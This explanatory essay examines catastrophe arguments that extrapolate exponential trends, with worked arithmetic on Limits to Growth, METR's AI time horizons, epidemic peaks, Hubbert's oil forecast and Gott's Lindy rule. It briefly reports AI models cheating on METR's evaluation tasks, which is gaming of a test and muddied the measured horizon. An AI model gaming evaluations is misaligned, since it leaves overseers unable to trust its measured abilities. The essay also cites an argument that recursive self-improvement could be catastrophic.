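# Judging catastrophe arguments that rest on extrapolated exponential trends

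## Exponential growth and the steps of the argument

Many warnings of catastrophe have the same form. Someone finds a quantity that has grown by a roughly constant percentage each year, extends the curve until it reaches a level that looks dangerous, and concludes that disaster will follow unless people act first. Thomas Malthus reasoned similarly about population and food in 1798. The best-known modern example is the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book in which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model, World3, to project population, industry, pollution and resource use about a century ahead. More recently, people have made similar arguments about artificial intelligence, where the growing quantity is often the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

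The arithmetic in these arguments is usually right, and people mostly disagree about the claims surrounding it. It still helps to work through the arithmetic first, because it shows how much an error in each claim would change the predicted date of the disaster.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-curve growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time. If it starts at x₀ and grows at a continuous rate r, its level at time t is

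x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt)

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. If a quantity grows at a continuous rate r, its doubling time D is ln 2 / r, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. Money at 7% interest doubles in about ten years.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with the level. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to the level, and the formula is

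x(t) = x₀ / (1 − t/t*)

which reaches infinity at the finite date t*. Nothing physical gets there, so the formula must fail before that date. World population behaved somewhat like this for three centuries. By the Club of Rome figures it grew at about 0.3% a year in 1650, a doubling time of nearly 250 years, and at 2.1% in 1970, a doubling time of 33.

An S-curve starts out exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. The standard case is the logistic curve, with ceiling K:

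x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · e^(−rt))

Its inflection point, the moment when growth per unit of time is greatest and starts to fall, comes at half the ceiling.

The table shows one example of each. All three start at 1 and initially grow by 2% a year. The hyperbola reaches infinity in year 50, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
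| 5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.13 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 | 2.48 |
| 100 | 7.39 | none | 5.06 |
| 200 | 54.60 | none | 9.04 |

After ten years no two of the curves differ by more than 3%, a gap that ordinary measurement error can hide. The hyperbola diverges from the others fairly soon after that. The S-curve is harder to tell from an exponential. The two stay within 5% of each other for forty years, while the quantity more than doubles, but after two centuries the exponential is six times as high. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has this problem with its own data. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an S-curve fitted only to the early data can give very different ceilings when those data change slightly.

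### The time to reach a threshold

If growth stays exponential, the time left before a quantity reaches some threshold is

T = D × log₂(threshold / present level)

The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings that remain. The Club of Rome book illustrates the effect with a French riddle for children. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover its pond on day 30. The owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29 and leaves one day to act. The lily would take one more day to cover a pond twice as large.

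For AI, the quantity in the formula is usually the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which a fitted curve gives a model a stated chance of success, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the measure. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person anywhere from a second or two to many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks. Each AI model tried each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the successes and failures, p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), in which p is the model's probability of success, t is the human time, σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and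 1, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. This curve runs over task length at a single date, so it has no bearing on whether progress over the years follows an S-curve. When the researchers plotted h against each model's release date, they found that it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025.

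The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them. METR notes that models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's reliability can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

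Suppose the dangerous level is ten times higher than people feared. Reaching it takes 3.3 more doublings, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about ten. At seven months per doubling, that adds 23 months. Press reports took a shorter doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the same 3.3 doublings add only 12 months. A tenfold error in the estimated level therefore delays the danger by one or two years.

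A mistake about the rate, by contrast, multiplies the whole waiting time. Suppose the threshold is a thousand times the present level, or about ten doublings away. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the quantity reaches it in three years, and with seven months it takes almost six. Raising the threshold would cause the same delay only if it went from a thousand times the present level to nearly a million. Doubling D delays the date by as much as squaring the ratio of threshold to present level. These arguments are therefore more sensitive to errors in the rate than to errors in the threshold, but only when the threshold is still far off. If the threshold seems to be one doubling away, a tenfold error in it matters more than a twofold error in the rate.

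The short history of the AI trend already contains an example of the date moving while the threshold stayed fixed. Kwa and colleagues set their threshold at a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and extrapolated to a central date of mid-2029. They added that the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, if it held, would bring the date forward to around 2027. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks of about one human working week. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes 2.1 doublings. At 3.6 months each, these would take a little over seven months and end in mid-2027, two years before the original central date.

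Of the two inputs, the level is less certain than the doubling time. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its enlarged set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be off if the stronger professionals had taken the harder tasks, a bias that remained untested.

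This gives some confidence in the past rate, but the formula requires the future rate. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this. Their sensitivity analysis covers noise in tasks, runs and models, but they attribute most of their real uncertainty to changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and ordinary work, which the analysis leaves out.

### Growing use of a fixed stock

Resource arguments need a slightly different calculation, since the danger comes from the total consumed and not from the yearly rate. Let s be the number of years that a stock would last at today's rate of use. If use grows at a rate r, total consumption by year T amounts to (e^(rT) − 1)/r years' worth of today's use. Setting this equal to s and solving for T gives what the Club of Rome book calls the exponential reserve index:

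T = ln(1 + rs) / r

If use grows by 3% a year, a supply that would last 100 years at constant use lasts 46, and a supply five times as large lasts only 92. The book's main example was chromium, whose known reserves would have lasted 420 years at constant use. But use was growing at 2.6% a year, so they would last 95 years, and five times the reserves would last only 154. Copper reserves would have lasted 36 years at constant use, 21 with growing use, and 48 with growing use and five times the reserves. The book concluded from similar arithmetic about farmland that exact figures for the earth's limits are "unimportant when viewed against the inexorable progress of exponential growth".

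The lesson is correct as long as r stays constant, but the formula's result depends heavily on r. A hundred-year supply at today's rate of use lasts 46 years if use grows by 3% a year, 69 years at 1% growth, and the full hundred at zero growth. If use shrinks by 1% a year, the supply never runs out, because all future consumption adds up to exactly a hundred years of use at today's rate. Lowering r by four percentage points therefore extends the supply from 46 years to forever, while having five times as much ore at 3% growth adds 46 years.

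The book did not treat the index as a forecast. It warned that real availability depends on ore grades, costs, mining technology and substitution. It also reported a separate simulation in which the price of chromium eventually rises, users switch to other metals, and mining nearly ends after 125 years. Doubling the reserves in that simulation added 20 years.

### The four premises

None of these formulas mentions a catastrophe. To get from a curve to a disaster, a person has to accept four further claims:

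1. The trend premise: the quantity has in fact grown exponentially.
2. The continuation premise: the growth will go on until it reaches the dangerous level.
3. The harm premise: reaching that level of the measured quantity brings the catastrophe.
4. The no-correction premise: people, prices or policy will not avert the harm in time.

In the 1972 Club of Rome version of the argument, the trend premise rests on a table of nineteen minerals and fuels. On the average estimate, consumption of nearly all of them would grow by 1% to 6.4% a year. Continued growth is a condition of the argument, since the book holds that most important resources will be extremely costly within a century, whatever one assumes about discoveries, substitution or recycling, "as long as the demand for resources continues to grow exponentially". The harm is a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industrial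 capacity. The book is less fatalistic about correction than its reputation suggests. Its second conclusion is that people can change the trends and reach a stable state, and its third is that starting early improves the odds. It expresses doubt that this would happen unprompted, because most policymakers seemed to be pursuing the opposite.

The AI version of the argument often starts from the time-horizon chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, calling it the best benchmark available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The trend premise is that the horizon doubles every few months, and the continuation premise is that it will reach a month or more of human work. Kwa and colleagues state the harm premise cautiously, saying they cannot rule out that a system with a one-month horizon could do catastrophic harm.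 They do not assert the no-correction premise, and they present measurements like theirs as a way to help people decide on safeguards.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes the full argument from trend to catastrophe. The growing quantity is the pace of AI research, which METR estimated had roughly doubled at the developer Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, perhaps less than a year away, and that the likely result is that everyone dies. Mowshowitz then lists ways this could fail to happen, which closely match the premises: the estimates could be wrong (trend), some bottleneck could get in the way (continuation), the results could matter less than expected (harm), or the laboratories could stop, either by choice or because someone makes them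 (no correction).

The conclusion needs all four premises, so a critic has to refute only one. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should multiply these probabilities and give the whole argument about a 41% chance. The remaining 59% is not the probability of safety, because disaster could still happen in another way. Suppose a critic of the 1972 book had shown that growth in the use of some metal was about to stop. The premise that growth continues would be false, but a hundred-year supply at constant use would still run out in a hundred years. Growth that follows an S-curve can also still reach the dangerous level if the curve's ceiling is above it.

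Some critics of the AI argument dispute the trend premise. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially", because no scale of capability exists on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reports a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in which tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The objection seriously weakens claims of steady progress, as well as any growth rate measured while models were moving through the range where difficulty barely rose. It does not show that month-long tasks are far away, and whether a one-month horizon is dangerous does not depend on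 the scale used to measure capability.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the harm premise by denying that the benchmark horizon tracks real work. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam still calls the capabilities impressive. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the real-world horizon grows as fast as the benchmark one, the danger arrives 18 months later at the faster doubling time and about three years later at the slower. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew dramatically more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If this holds up, it matters far more than the factor of 33 because it concerns the growth rate itself.

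## Whether data can show that growth is about to level off

The common objection that growth in a finite world has to stop somewhere defeats a catastrophe argument only if growth stops below the dangerous level. A sceptic therefore has to say roughly where the curve will level off, and the data collected so far are not much help with this until late in the growth.

### Why early data barely limit the ceiling

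One can rewrite the logistic curve so that the ceiling K appears only once:

x(t) = x₀ · e^(rt) / (1 + (x₀/K) · (e^(rt) − 1))

The numerator, x₀ · e^(rt), is plain exponential growth. The ceiling K affects the curve only through the second term of the denominator, which is roughly that exponential divided by K. While the quantity is far below its ceiling, this term is close to zero and the curve is nearly exponential. Its proportional growth rate is r · (1 − x/K), which is still 99% of r when the quantity is at 1% of the ceiling and 90% of r when it is at 10%.

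Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. The table compares unlimited growth with two S-curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of ten.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
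| 16 | 65,536 | 8,676 | 985 |

After six years and sixtyfold growth, the two S-curves are still less than 6% apart. In practice they are even harder to tell apart, because anyone fitting them must also estimate the growth rate r, and a slightly higher r can offset a lower ceiling. If r is 1% higher on the curve with the lower ceiling, the gap stays under 2% for all six years. By year 8 the original curves differ by more than a fifth, which good data might reveal, but by then the lower curve is only two years from its inflection point.

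### Forecasting the peak of an epidemic

Epidemiologists are better equipped than most forecasters to predict when growth will level off, because they know why infections grow exponentially and why they stop, and they get new counts every day. Even so, Castro, Ares and colleagues concluded that nobody can forecast an epidemic's turning point precisely before it arrives (*The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, 2020).

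They worked with a standard model of infection and added a lockdown. Infected people infect others at a rate β and stop being infectious, through recovery or death, at a rate g. Susceptible people enter lockdown at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. While few people have been infected, the number of infections at first grows at the rate β − g. As the lockdown takes hold, the rate drifts towards

β · p/(p + q) − g

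where p/(p + q) is the share of susceptible people who end up outside the lockdown. If the result is negative, infections peak and decline. If it is positive, they go on growing exponentially at a slower rate until the disease runs short of people to infect. The curve bends downwards in both cases, so the bend is no sign that the epidemic is under control.

The preprint *Predictability* (2020) fits this model to Spanish case counts up to 29 March 2020. With typical values from the fit, infections double every 1.7 days at first and eventually every 31 days, which would look like a plateau for a while but is still exponential growth. If about 0.3% of confined people left lockdown each day instead of 0.7%, infections would peak, but the model's number of infections on 29 March would differ by only about 6%.

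Castro and colleagues used all the parameter values that fitted the data and found a 26% chance that infections would peak under the measures then in force. Infections did peak, around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, so the peak doesn't show that the forecast was bad. A stronger result comes from a test in which the researchers generated complete, error-free counts from the model itself and tried to predict the future from the growing phase alone. The range of possible futures remained wide, and adding more days of data did not always narrow it.

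Other outbreaks mostly fit this picture. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, which covers the Zika epidemic in Brazil, estimates of the final number of cases stabilised only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applies S-curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto and finds that they could identify turning points 5 to 10 days after they occurred, including the point at which the outbreak started growing again after levelling off. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown*, however, reports a forecast, finished on 10 April 2022, that correctly put the turning point on 13 April. That is three days' notice in a city under strict lockdown, which is about the most that the findings of Castro and colleagues would lead one to expect.

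### The dispute over METR's time horizons

In early 2026 the same problem came up over AI. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. They found an inflection point that had already passed, on 6 June 2025, whereas METR's researchers had tried an S-curve and found one far in the future. Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

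The two fits weight the evidence in almost opposite ways. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which measures misses as percentages, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared miss in minutes. If a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of twenty seconds when the true figure is two, and misses a two-hour model by 10%, the tenfold mistake adds 0.09 to the sum of squares in minutes and the 10% mistake adds 144. In natural logarithms, the tenfold mistake adds 5.3 and the 10% mistake adds 0.009. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and hardly at all on the growth from 2019 to 2024. That might be reasonable for predicting next year's horizon in hours, but the logarithmic fit is better suited to this dispute, which is about whether the percentage growth rate has stayed constant.

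Two models from 2025 show how much the look of a trend depends on the chart's scale. Ge and colleagues saw recent progress as the nearly straight middle part of an S-curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates at the time, which gave o3 a horizon of 92 minutes and GPT-5, released 113 days later, a horizon of 137 minutes. (METR has since revised o3's figure to 110.) Going from 92 to 137 minutes in 113 days means doubling every 197 days, slightly faster than the 207 days of METR's long-run trend. So the months around the supposed inflection point look ordinary on a logarithmic chart.

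The comparison of errors, 27 against 340, is weaker evidence than it seems. An exponential is an S-curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best S-curve always fits at least as well as the best exponential, even if growth is truly exponential. METR also didn't choose its curve to minimise squared minutes, so scoring it that way puts it at a disadvantage. This effect can be large. A more flexible exponential model in the same paper, which includes curves like METR's as a limiting case, had an error of 2,875, more than eight times METR's, because Ge and colleagues had fitted it to success rates on the tasks and not to the horizons. All these errors are also in-sample, measured on the same 15 models used to fit the curves. A proper test would fit both curves without the latest models and see which predicted them better.

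Ge and colleagues acknowledge nearly all of this. They call the comparison unfair, say that data alone cannot rule out either shape, and present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a forecast. Their claim that the data do "not support exponential growth" is too strong given those caveats.

Horizons were between one and a half and two hours around June 2025, the supposed inflection point, so the ceiling would be twice that, or three to four hours. This can now be tested against later models. The table shows METR's estimates for models released since, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes them from METR's data file.

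| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 |

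All six central estimates are above the ceiling. Four of the intervals extend down to it, so those estimates are weak evidence individually, but the intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are entirely above it. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, but its estimate for Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours on both the old set and the new. METR added Opus 4.5 to its public page on 19 December 2025, so an estimate above the ceiling was already public when Ge and colleagues released their preprint, dated 9 February 2026.

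The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the paper first among forecasts that predicted a trend would level off too early, before official projections of solar power and birth rates. That is a little harsh on a paper with so many caveats, but the curve's forecast was wrong.

People who extrapolated the exponential also got the numbers wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and in March Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. If the press report of a working week (about 40 hours) by November is right, the best horizon so far is around the January forecast's 80th percentile and well below the March guess.

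If the horizon started to level off now, the data might not show it for some time. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long. When a model can do nearly everything on a test, its score stops rising whether or not the model is still improving. Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. Metavert reports that METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it left those runs out, and over 270 if it counted cheating as success, a range of more than four doublings.

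Looking at only one developer's models can also mislead. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 5.9 hours, and GPT-5.4, three months later, had 5.7. Anyone following OpenAI alone would have seen a plateau, but a month later an Anthropic model had three times GPT-5.4's horizon. METR added longer tasks in its November update and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

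More careful statistics do not settle the shape of the trend. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports a reanalysis that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, the way examiners score a test whose questions vary in difficulty. It tries four paths for ability over time. One is a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, two allow faster growth, and the fourth is an S-curve. All four do about equally well on an estimate of how accurately they predict data left out of the fit, but their forecasts differ widely. The straight line reaches a horizon of one working month in September 2028 and the fastest path in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never reaches it. A METR researcher objected that the analysis left out the models before 2024, but including them changed little.

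Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method estimates a model's horizon without using its release date, so it does not build the exponential pattern into the results. The past trend is therefore as real as the horizons themselves, but it does not show what shape future growth will take.

Horizons of 12 and 17 hours refute a predicted ceiling of four hours, but they can't rule out a higher one. A sceptic who refits the curve after each release can keep finding a new ceiling. A predicted plateau is worth acting on only if it includes a specific level and a reason for that level that doesn't come from the curve.

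### Successive S-curves

Ge and colleagues offer such a reason in the second half of their paper, and it is the more interesting half. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more data and larger networks. The other is reasoning, the training of models to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve:

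h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here d is the release date, b and r are the S-curves for base ability and reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted curve for base ability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the one for reasoning has its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The single S-curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, so fitting a different formula to the same data moved the last inflection point later by exactly a year.

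To see how such a product behaves, Ge and colleagues simplify it to k technologies at even intervals α:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Each factor grows at a rate close to 1 before its inflection point and close to 0 after it. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, so here it is roughly the number of technologies that have yet to level off. With four technologies, it starts near 4, falls by about one at each inflection point, and ends near 0. The paper proves bounds showing that the product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, that its growth slows step by step until the last, and that it then stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum.

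Multiplying S-curves is therefore not enough to produce a steady exponential. With a fixed set of technologies, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, even if the fall is hard to see at first. The rate stays constant only if new technologies start to contribute as fast as old ones run out. The horizon's growth rate has if anything risen, so new technologies have apparently arrived at least fast enough to sustain it. Ge and colleagues conclude that the forecast depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, which they leave to people who know the field.

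Their two-technology version has also held up poorly. It matches METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Extending the seven-month trend from o3's 110 minutes gives about eight hours for that date. The reasoning factor would by then be around half its ceiling, so it could at most double afterwards. A working week is five times eight hours, so if that report is right, either the base model is still improving a great deal or something else is contributing. The report is weaker evidence than a published METR measurement, though the Mythos Preview estimate from April points the same way.

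The world airspeed record shows how long a succession of technologies can sustain growth and how that growth can end. Propeller aircraft held the record until the Second World War, when it stood at 755 km/h. A jet raised it to 975 in 1945, and later jets had taken it past 1,800 by 1956. An S-curve fitted to the propeller records would have correctly shown propeller aircraft levelling off, but it would have missed the higher speeds that jets made possible. In 1976 an American SR-71, whose engines worked partly as ramjets at high speed, reached about 3,530 km/h, and the record has not moved since.

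*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the final plateau to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better once ramjets had reached their limit. The history of rocket planes supports this. In 1967 the X-15 flew at about twice the speed of the SR-71, so faster flight was physically possible, but few people had a use for it that justified the cost. An engineer could have estimated the limit of each engine, but predicting that the succession of engines would stop also required knowing what governments and airlines would pay for.

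### Ceilings from outside the curve

The American geologist M. King Hubbert made the best-known forecast of this kind in 1956, in the paper *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*. He took the ceiling from geologists' estimates of how much oil the United States could ever produce, not from the production figures, which had been rising for nearly a century. Total production up to any date then follows an S-curve that levels off at this amount, and annual production follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks when about half the oil is gone. The peak came around 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels and around 1970 if it was 200 billion, so a third more oil delayed it by about five years. The Club of Rome's arithmetic also shows this weak effect of larger reserves.

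American production did peak in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day. Hubbert had predicted that date using his higher ceiling, though actual output at the peak was about 17% above his curve. The forecast was still a remarkable success, because production was rising when he wrote and nothing in the production data showed when it would peak. The forecast looked better and better for nearly four decades afterwards, as output fell to about 5 million barrels a day by 2008.

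Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, and began to produce oil from shale and other dense rock that earlier wells could not tap profitably. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2023. Hubbert's ceiling was a limit on how much of the oil in the ground people could extract with the methods and prices they expected, and it held only until those changed. A ceiling based on evidence from outside the curve is much better than one fitted to the curve, but it usually depends on assumptions about technology.

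For AI, the nearest equivalent is research on the inputs to training. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimated how large a training run could be by the end of the decade. Its central estimate was about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. Electric power was the tightest limit. A single site might draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a network of sites 2 to 45. Chip production would allow several times more computing than power would, and the supply of training data seemed a looser limit still. The cost would run to hundreds of billions of dollars, so the growth depends on investors expecting returns of that order. In Epoch's follow-up, *What Will AI Look Like in 2030?* (2025), David Owen also judged growth to 2030 feasible, with similar costs and power needs in gigawatts.

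These are estimates of the most computing developers could use, and nobody has a reliable formula for converting computing into time horizons. They can still help us judge whether a physical ceiling is likely to arrive early enough to matter. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours at the end of 2026 and doubles every seven months, the older, slower pace. By the end of 2030 it would have doubled almost seven times and would exceed two years of human work. It would reach the one-month level that worried Kwa and colleagues after only about two doublings, so if growth keeps up even this slower pace, limits that take hold around 2030 would come too late to prevent that.

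Growth could slow sooner because of how developers divide their spending. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, started from a small share, so developers could increase it much faster than their total budgets. They can't keep doing that once the share is large. This argument gives a cause and a date, which the fitted S-curves lacked, and readers can check it against how developers spend their computing budgets. It predicts slower exponential growth, not a plateau. At threefold a year, the horizon would still grow from a working week to a working month in about sixteen months.

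## How long trends continue when their cause is not understood

Forecasters of AI can estimate how many data centres companies will build, but they can't say how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data or why larger models keep doing better. For people who distrust every model that tries to fill these gaps, Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* proposes the default assumption that an unexplained process will go on for about as long as it has already lasted. The tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures is called the Lindy effect.

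### The Lindy rule

The essay counts AI progress from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, so the median expectation is seven more years. It puts the chance of an end within two years at 22%. Both figures follow from one formula. If a trend has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

P = a / (a + t)

With a = 7 and t = 2, the probability of lasting that much longer is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves 22% for an earlier end. With t = 7 it is one half, so the median is seven more years. The average under this formula is infinite, because rare but extremely long survivals raise it without limit, so the essay is wrong to say that the process will last seven more years "on average".

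The formula comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who assumed in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) that an observer sees a process at a random moment of its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A process that has lasted a years will last at least t more years exactly when that share is a/(a + t) or less, which has probability a/(a + t).

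By Gott's own account, the idea came to him in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He reasoned that his visit had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the wall's life. If a quarter of that life had passed, the wall would last another three times its current age, and if three quarters had passed, it would last another third of its current age. He therefore told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

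In the published version, Gott preferred a 95% range, which puts the remaining duration between 1/39 and 39 times the past duration. For a seven-year-old trend in AI, that is between two months and 273 years.

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks even this is too strong. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he accepts that half of all processes picked at random moments will be in the first half of their lives, but only as long as nobody knows their ages. Once the age is known, the relevant comparison is with other processes that reached the same age, and their remaining time depends on how long such processes usually last. For example, half the people at a baseball game may be in the first half of their lives, but a 60-year-old in the crowd does not have a 50% chance of reaching 120.

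Caves offered to bet Gott on this. In 1999 members of Caves's department owned 24 dogs, six of them more than ten years old. Caves would bet $1,000 on each of the six, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its current age. Gott declined, and none of the six dogs lived that long.

Gott replied that the rule applies to the whole group of dogs, not to a selection of the oldest. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, also reports a larger test on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. The 95% range was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one still undecided. This supports the range for a mixed group of long-serving and new leaders, but it is little evidence on whether 22% is right for a single trend whose age we know, which was Caves's objection.

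Caves does allow the rule where nobody can identify any natural time scale. Mathematically, it then amounts to assuming that the probability of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T². Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how something like this can arise even if a process never becomes more robust. Suppose it has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. Each year it survives is evidence that the chance is low. In a simple version of this, half of all comparable trends last longer than b years, and a trend that has already lasted a years lasts at least t more with probability

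(a + b) / (a + b + t)

Gott's rule is the limiting case in which b, the median length of comparable trends, is zero. If the median is instead five years, the chance that AI progress ends within two years falls from the 22% given by Gott's rule to 14%. So even rough knowledge of how long similar trends last changes the estimate substantially.

AI also has time scales of its own. For example, limits on electric power and investment could start to slow its growth around 2030. Alexander's essay explicitly leaves these limits out, offering the 22% as what to expect "ignoring everything we know". A forecaster with a reasonable estimate of the limits would do better to use it instead.

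### Start dates and what counts as a change

The result also depends on which trend one has in mind. The table applies the formula to several candidates at the end of 2026.

| Trend | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing described by Gordon Moore in 1965 | 61 | 3% |
| AI progress since 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| AI progress since 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons since 2024 | 3 | 40% |
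| Recent speed-up at Anthropic, if a year old | 1 | 67% |

The choice between the long-run trend and the faster one matters less for a catastrophe argument than it appears from the table. The continuation premise depends on the chance that growth lasts until the dangerous level, and a faster trend gets there sooner. On the long-run trend, with seven years behind it and a doubling time of seven months, the chance of getting from a horizon of a working week to one of a working month is 85%. On the faster trend, with three years behind it and a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is 83%. For a threshold a thousand times the present level, the chances are 55% on the long-run trend and 50% on the faster one. It would be a mistake to combine the long history of the slow trend with the speed of the fast one, which would raise the last figure to 70%.

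Gott's rule also assumes that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life, and this assumption is harder to repair. Gott would not apply the rule to a marriage at the wedding, because the guests are there to see it begin. The present isn't a random moment for AI either, because people are asking about it now that it is improving so fast. If trends attract attention when they are young, the rule underestimates how much longer they will last, and if they attract it near their peak, the rule overestimates it. Nobody seems to have measured which is more common.

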